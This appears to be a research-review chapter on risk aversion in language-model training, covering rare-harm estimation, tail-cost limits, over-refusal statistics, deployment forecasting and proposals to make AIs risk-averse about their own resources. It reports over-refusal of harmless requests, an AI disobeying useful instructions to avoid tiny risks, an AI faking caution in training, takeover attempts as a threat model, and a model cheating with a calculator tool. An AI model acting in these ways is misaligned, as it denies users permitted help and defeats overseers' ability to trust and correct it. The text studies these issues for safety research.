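Sampling 10,000 answers per prompt takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also sampled from an unsafe version of each model, which they made by altering its internal activity. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For example, if the original writes a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version writes it half the time, each occurrence counts as 0.0002. The average over all samples is then 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, the correct rate of one in 10,000. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of that size.

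The unsafe version may still produce different kinds of harm from the original. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) generated a billion responses from a small model to collect real examples of rare behaviours such as profanity, then checked how closely various methods reproduced them. No method was accurate with little compute. Prompting the model and altering its activity both stopped improving after about 100,000 model calls. Fine-tuning on real examples caught up only after about a million calls, most of which were used to find the examples. The method that Zhao and colleagues had adapted for their second model did no better. Developers can use such methods to find harmful answers, but finding none is weak evidence that a model is safe.

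### When the worst cases can't be brought under the limit

Tetteh and Fleming measured how often severe cases still occur under a limit on average cost. They used Safety-Gymnasium's navigation tasks, where a robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push objects while avoiding hazards, and its locomotion tasks, where a robot has to run without breaking a speed limit. Each episode lasted up to 1,000 steps and had a cost limit of 25. The researchers ran every trained policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten worst.

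On three navigation tasks, five standard algorithms had worst-tenth costs of 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit. Most of these policies also exceeded the limit on average, so a test of average cost would have caught them. The table includes some policies that such a test would have missed. SAC-Lagrangian and CPO limit average cost. OQ-SAC, the researchers' adaptation of ORAC, combines optimistic exploration with a penalty on the worst costs.

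| Task | Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Worst-tenth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 (navigation) | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| PointPush1 (navigation) | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah (locomotion) | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |

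Stronger constraints did not solve the problem in navigation. The researchers tried penalties based on the worst recent episodes, estimates of the worst costs for each action, and a running record of how much of the limit remained. On PointGoal1, rewards fell towards zero while the worst-tenth cost stayed above about 130.

In locomotion, OQ-SAC met the limit in every run on three of the four tasks and in four of five runs on the other. This gives little support to a split attitude, because the policies also stayed safe on the two tasks where the researchers removed either the optimistic exploration or the focus on the worst costs.

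Tetteh and Fleming found that the worst cases were controllable only where the policy could often be safe and successful in the same episode. OQ-SAC kept within the limit in every HalfCheetah episode they examined and earned high rewards. On PointButton1, a navigation task, only 7% of its episodes were both safe and successful. Frequent safe episodes aren't enough to control the worst cases. In one run with two hazards, 94% of episodes met the limit, but the worst tenth averaged 116. All the controllable tasks were locomotion tasks, so some other difference between locomotion tasks and the rest could explain the result.

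Developers of language models can make a similar check before tightening a limit by sampling answers to each kind of request and counting how many an independent judge rates as both safe and helpful. Questions about a child's dose have many such answers. If a kind of request has almost none, a stricter limit will mostly produce refusals.

### Harm aversion that turns into refusal

Refusing is the easiest way to satisfy a strict limit on harm, because a refusal's harm score is low and certain. Suppose a good answer about a medicine has an estimated harm score of −1 with a standard deviation of 0.8, and a refusal has a score of −2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If developers add two standard deviations for safety, the answer's score rises to 0.6 and the refusal's to −1.8. The answer now exceeds a limit of 0, although it is very probably safe. Bai and colleagues saw an early form of this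 problem in 2022, when their policies told mildly annoyed users to seek therapy.

A model can become more cautious about harm without refusing many more harmless requests. According to Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, published in August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 responded harmlessly to 98.76% of harmful requests, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. It refused 0.08% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Opus 4, a difference within the margin of error. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* reports a clearer increase for a later model. Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5, and its refusals were mainly on subjects such as chemical weapons and cybersecurity.

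Models can refuse requests in specialised fields much more often than their average refusal rates on ordinary requests suggest. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. The prompts in each set gave the same task with different targets, such as a human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Models refused between 0.6% and 94.9% of the prompts.

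Weidener and colleagues tested whether models refuse the right prompts by subtracting the refusal rate on the harmless targets from the rate on the most dangerous ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.79, but ranked only seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7's difference was 65% smaller than its predecessors', and it was no better at catching dangerous targets. The measure is imperfect because even the prompts about dangerous targets described legitimate research, so refusing them isn't always right. A count of refusals also leaves out partial answers, which half of the 18 leading models often gave for dangerous targets.

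Refusals can come from the system around a model rather than from its training. Weidener and colleagues attribute the refusals of Anthropic's models mainly to that system, because 99.8% of them cited safety policy in much the same way. The surrounding system also complicated tests of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic reported very low over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes one outside test in which an older model took over on about 8% of tasks, and another in which nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. To measure the effect of a training objective, developers have to test the model without the surrounding system's filters. They can use matched prompts that keep the same wording and change only the risk.

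### Five measurements and four training runs

An evaluation of the split attitude needs at least five results, which developers should report separately:

- *Typical quality* is the average helpfulness of one answer per prompt.
- *Best-of-k quality* is the helpfulness of the answer that a realistic selector picks from k drafts. An independent judge should score it, because the training reward may overrate the winner.
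- *Diversity* is how much the k drafts differ in ways that readers notice.
- *Tail cost* is the average harm in a stated worst fraction of answers, together with a count of severe cases.
- *Refusals of harmless requests* include partial answers that leave out what the user needed.

A single combined score would let one result hide another. For example, a policy could lower its tail cost by refusing more often and still score well overall if its stories had improved.

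To find out which part of the objective caused each result, developers then have to train four versions of the model: one with both risk attitudes, one with only variance-seeking, one with only harm aversion, and one with neither. All four should use the same data, computing budget and KL limit, and each needs several training runs.

Suppose the tail harm is 6 with neither attitude, 9 with variance-seeking alone and 2 with harm aversion alone. If it is also 2 with both, harm aversion has contained the extra risk from variance-seeking. If it is 5, variance-seeking has added 3, as much as it did without harm aversion. Developers should also compare best-of-k quality across these four combinations. If quality doesn't fall without variance-seeking, they can leave it out and avoid the risk.

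### How many tests are enough

If n independent trials produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the rate of harm is about 3/n. Bounding the rate of severe harm at one in 10,000 therefore took 30,000 trials without a failure. A run of 3,000 trials without harm supports a bound of 0.1%, and a bound of 0.001% takes about 300,000 trials. One harmful answer in 3,000 trials raises the bound from 0.1% to about 0.16%.

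Repeated answers to the same prompt aren't independent trials. Suppose a policy always gives a harmful answer to 1% of prompts and never to the rest. A test with 100 answers to each of 30 prompts has 3,000 answers but misses the harm 74% of the time. A test with 3,000 different prompts would almost certainly find it. In *RefusalBench*, seven models each refused all 75 attempts at clearly harmful requests, but those attempts came from only 15 prompts. Even if the attempts were independent, the true refusal rate could be as low as 95.1%.

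The bound also holds only if the judge catches every harmful answer. If it catches 80%, a bound of 0.1% becomes 0.125%. Comparing models also takes large samples. Developers need about 6,800 harmless prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a refusal rate of 0.23% from one of 0.05% at the usual 5% significance level.

### Forecasting harm in wider use

A popular model answers far more prompts than any test contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test prompt is to produce a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the ten worst prompts. In their formula, the negative logarithm of the worst prompt's probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, so the probability rises.

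Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third with a tenfold increase in prompts. If the same pattern holds, the chance will be about one in 460 (10⁻²·⁶⁷) for the worst of 10,000 prompts and about one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. Developers can therefore use a test to forecast harmful answers even if the test itself produces none.

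Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000 attempts to get dangerous chemical or biological information, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. Most of these forecasts were based on the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful text, which is easier to calculate than the probability that it would give any harmful answer. The method also depends on later prompts resembling the earlier ones, but attackers may change their approach once they see how a model responds.

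In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI used real prompts instead. Before a release, they took conversations with an earlier model and replaced its last answer with one from the new model. They measured how often the new answers contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these rates with those after release.

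For kinds of disallowed content whose rates changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time. Tests using difficult prompts selected from past failures did so 54% of the time. But when the researchers predicted the rates for GPT-5.4 before seeing the results, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that nothing would change. The worst forecast was for a form of cheating with the calculator tool, where the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this 21-fold error mainly to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones.

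They expected to detect new kinds of misbehaviour down to a rate of about 0.003%, which by the 3/n rule corresponds to 100,000 answers.

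## Whether the trained model takes on the risk attitude itself

These tests evaluate the answers a model writes. They don't show how the model would choose between a safe option and a gamble if it were running an agent. Developers can train a model with a risk-averse objective and still get one that isn't risk-averse.

Suppose developers train a chat model to limit harm in its worst 5% of answers, then put it in charge of repairing a database. One repair is sure to lose 5 records. Another has a 10% chance of losing 40 and otherwise loses none, so it loses 4 on average. A risk-neutral agent would choose the second repair, and a sufficiently risk-averse one would choose the first. The safety training gives the model no reason to prefer either, because its cost model scored the harmfulness of sentences, and "use the first repair" and "use the second repair" are equally harmless sentences.

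Published tests of risk-averse training don't show whether the model itself becomes risk-averse. Chaudhary and colleagues judged their method by the rewards the model earned on the worst prompts, and never offered the model a gamble. Liu and colleagues gave their model an adjustable level of risk aversion, but they also scored only its answers.

A model can also become risk-averse without a risk-averse objective. A model trained to imitate cautious choices may choose cautiously itself, even though the training only minimises its average error. Researchers have to offer a model gambles to find out its attitude to risk.

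### Attitudes that models already have

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, started with a 13-question test from financial planning. One question is a choice between $1,000 in cash, a 50% chance of $5,000, a 25% chance of $10,000 and a 5% chance of $100,000. All six models scored in the average range, but prompts could change the scores a lot. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, scored 22.7 with a neutral prompt, 15.9 with a cautious one and 44.6 with an aggressive one.

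The models had similar scores but differed in how predictable their choices were. Wang and colleagues also offered the models pairs of lotteries and fitted utility curves to their choices. The best curve predicted 94% of the choices of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but only 60% of those of a reasoning model built on Llama, where random guessing would predict 50%. Some models may therefore have no consistent attitude to risk. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik compared the risky choices of 20 models and also found a contrast between reasoning and conversational models.

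Wang and colleagues shifted a model's risk attitude by picking a target utility curve, using it to label the better lottery in each pair, and training the model on those labels. This worked more reliably than prompting, which moved choices in the right direction but not by a controlled amount. According to a summary of *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, worked better than plain imitation.

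Ordinary safety training also seems to shift models' risk attitudes unintentionally. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, studied 50 models and found that tuning for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse in economic decisions. A 10% increase in a model's ethics score reduced its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%, and prompts did not remove the effect. This is a problem if a model is meant to seek variance in helpfulness while avoiding risk of harm, because training against harm may also make it cautious where caution has no benefit. But the tuning combined three aims, so harmlessness may not be the only cause.

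### Caution about an AI's own resources

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes making AIs risk-averse, but only about resources they control, such as money and computing time. This is meant as a second line of defence in case an AI has goals its developers didn't intend. Such an AI might try to seize power because it has little to lose. Paying it for its work would give it something to lose, but a risk-neutral AI with a 50% chance of taking over the universe would want more than half the universe in return for not trying.

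A risk-averse AI would accept far less. Thornley and MacAskill suggest the utility function

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars and α sets how risk-averse it is. With an α of 0.01, the AI values a coin toss between $0 and $100 at about $38. No amount of wealth is worth more than 1 unit of utility, so a 50% chance of successful rebellion is worth at most 0.5. If the AI believes there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay, an offer of $394 is worth slightly more than that:

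0.51 · (1 − exp(−3.94)) ≈ 0.5001

At a discount rate of 10% a year, this is a wage of about 10 cents a day.

Too much risk aversion creates a different danger. With an α of 0.1, the AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than accept an offer of a 51% chance of $394, though it would accept the offer with an α of 0.01.

This constant risk aversion lets an agent judge independent gambles separately without choosing a dominated combination. It also lets developers check a choice without knowing how much the AI already owns.

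Thornley and MacAskill expect models to learn the attitude quickly. They cite a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues in which one pass through 32 examples was enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse.

The plan fails if the AI thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than people are to pay. An AI that already wants vast resources might also fake caution during training.

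### Other attitudes towards other people's outcomes

An AI that is cautious about its own money doesn't have to be cautious about everything else. Thornley and MacAskill compare it to a hedge-fund trader who may be risk-averse about personal wealth but whose bonuses reward something closer to risk neutrality with the fund's money.

Suppose an AI with an α of 0.01 manages an investment that can earn a user $0, $50,000 or $100,000, and the AI is paid $0, $60 or $230 respectively. These payments give the AI utilities of 0, 0.45 and 0.90, so it is indifferent between a certain $50,000 for the user and a coin toss between $0 and $100,000. It would prefer the coin toss if the middle payment were less than $60, and the certain $50,000 if it were more.

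A similar scheme could pay little for a decent opening line and a lot for an excellent one. The AI would then take risks with its drafts while staying cautious about its own resources. But the scheme needs an accurate measure of quality. Otherwise, an AI that sought the largest payments could exploit the same scoring errors as a policy trained on a reward model.

The proposal also gives a reason against making a model extremely risk-averse about harm in the wider world. Under the same curve with an α of 0.01, a one-in-100-million chance of losing 2,000 units outweighs any possible gain. If the units measured human welfare, the AI might avoid a tiny risk by disobeying a useful instruction, or by doing something far worse. Thornley and MacAskill therefore advise against combining this attitude with a goal of maximising welfare without constraints, and think it fits better with an AI that follows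 instructions within fixed rules. A limit on harm in a model's own answers avoids this problem because it gives the model no reason to control what anyone else does.

### Would a bolder AI be easier to catch?

In the forum discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, some readers argued that it would be better for AIs to be willing to gamble. They argued that such an AI is more likely to attempt a takeover early, while it is still weak and will probably fail, whereas a cautious AI might wait until it was strong enough to win. After a failed attempt, people could study the AI, and governments might be persuaded to cooperate.

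Thornley replies that relying on failed takeover attempts as warning shots accepts a serious near-term risk, because an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success. Thornley also doubts that most failed attempts would leave clear evidence, because people could dismiss them as malfunctions. Developers could instead pay a risk-averse AI to reveal its goals or do safety research. MacAskill replied in Forethought's newsletter that an AI that disclosed its misalignment for payment would have a similar effect to a warning shot, without the damage.

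The objection still has some force. A failed takeover would probably convince more people than a confession an AI company had paid for, and a very cautious AI might avoid deals as well as rebellions. But the argument for boldness depends on the early attempts failing, and nobody can guarantee that they will.

### From small prizes to astronomical ones

Developers can afford to offer an AI only small prizes during training, but its caution has to hold when the stakes are enormous. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether it does. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on hypothetical gambles with prizes up to $100. They then tested it at stakes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger, where a "Cooperate" option offered a better chance of a smaller prize.

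The conference abstract and the version from July 2026 give different figures for how often the model chose to cooperate.

| Training method | Conference abstract | July 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.45% | 2% |
| Imitation | 65% | 70% |
| Tie training | 67% | 70% |
| DPO | 46% | 52% |
| Activation steering | No figure | 39% |

Tie training is imitation in which some questions have two or more equally good options. Activation steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs. According to the conference abstract, steering did poorly on Qwen and Gemma but better on Llama.

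Even with the best methods, the model chose the risky option about 30% of the time. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues conclude that the caution doesn't yet generalise consistently enough to be a reliable failsafe. They also trained a reward model that preferred risk-averse reasoning to the alternatives in 99.6% of comparisons. This suggests that a model can recognise cautious reasoning far more reliably than a similar model makes cautious choices.

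### Does caution spread to other goods?

The conference abstract also reports that caution about money partly carried over to GPU-hours, lives saved and a user's money. This helps if developers want general caution, but not if they want a model that avoids risk of harm while seeking variance in helpfulness, since that requires caution about one thing not to carry over to others.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to set such a boundary in words. They wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character that was to be cautious only with its own resources and to follow a user's preferences with the user's money. They then trained the original model to answer more like a teacher, which was a copy of the model with the description in its prompt. The training prompts were open-ended and contained no menus of gambles.

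The table shows how often two models made the choice that the target curve (α = 0.01) ranks highest. The character rows use whichever of twelve descriptions did best on choices about the AI's own money.

| Model and training | Own money, astronomical stakes | GPU-hours | Lives saved | User's money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B, none | 4.0% | 18.7% | 16.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-4-12B, character | 86.7% | 75.2% | 32.0% | 57.3% |
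| Gemma-4-12B, tie training | 57.5% | 82.6% | 51.3% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, none | 2.5% | 23.3% | 14.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, character | 96.5% | 81.3% | 14.7% | 26.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B, tie training | 86.5% | 54.4% | 34.7% | 80.7% |

On the larger model, character training produced strong caution about the AI's own resources and almost none about lives or a user's money. Character training included a statement about users to set this boundary. When the larger model was given tie training, which had no such statement, its caution spread to the user's money. On the smaller model, caution spread with both methods. The larger model's result with character training is the best evidence here that a model can hold separate risk attitudes toward different goods. But Dhoot and colleagues didn't test character training without the statement about users, so the statement may not be what kept the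 attitudes separate. They also didn't train a model to seek risk in one good while avoiding it in another.

The larger model's caution was also cruder than its score suggests. When Dhoot and colleagues replaced the menu with a budget to divide, the model put nothing into the gamble on any of 64 questions, although the right share was between 8% and 69%. It also turned down all 64 favourable gambles in another test. After imitation training, Qwen3.5-9B made the opposite mistake, giving risk-neutral answers to 98% of the budget questions. Qwen3.8-27B did much better after character training, getting 86% of the budget questions and 98% of the favourable gambles right.

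As a side effect, character training also made all four models more willing, on average, to take a smaller reward sooner. Qwen3.8-27B did so 33% of the time before training and 67% to 78% of the time afterwards, depending on the description. Training the same model to play an unrelated character, who looks after a small-town mineral collection, raised the rate to 53%, so the method itself probably caused part of the change.

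### Whose attitude should an agent follow?

If developers can set an agent's risk attitude, they have to decide whose attitude to give it. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, by Hayley Clatterbuck, Clinton Castro and Arvo Muñoz Morán, describes two ways to think of an agent. A *proxy* represents its user and should take the risks the user would take. An *off-the-shelf tool* is a product for getting good results, so its developer sets its attitude or allows only a narrow range of attitudes.

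Suppose a user would happily stake their savings on a new company. An agent acting as the user's proxy would make the investment, while one designed as a tool might refuse to risk more than a tenth of the money. The proxy respects the user's choice, but a reckless agent can expose its developer to legal, reputational and moral liability. The risk can also fall entirely on other people, which is a reason to let users choose how adventurous a story should be without letting them loosen the limit on dangerous answers.

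A proxy also needs to know its user's attitude to risk. Rethink Priorities considers three ways to teach the proxy this attitude: imitating the user's choices, describing the attitude in a prompt, and learning a model of the user's preferences. Each needs data about how the user handles risk, and Rethink Priorities argues that some ways of collecting that data are much more reliable than others.
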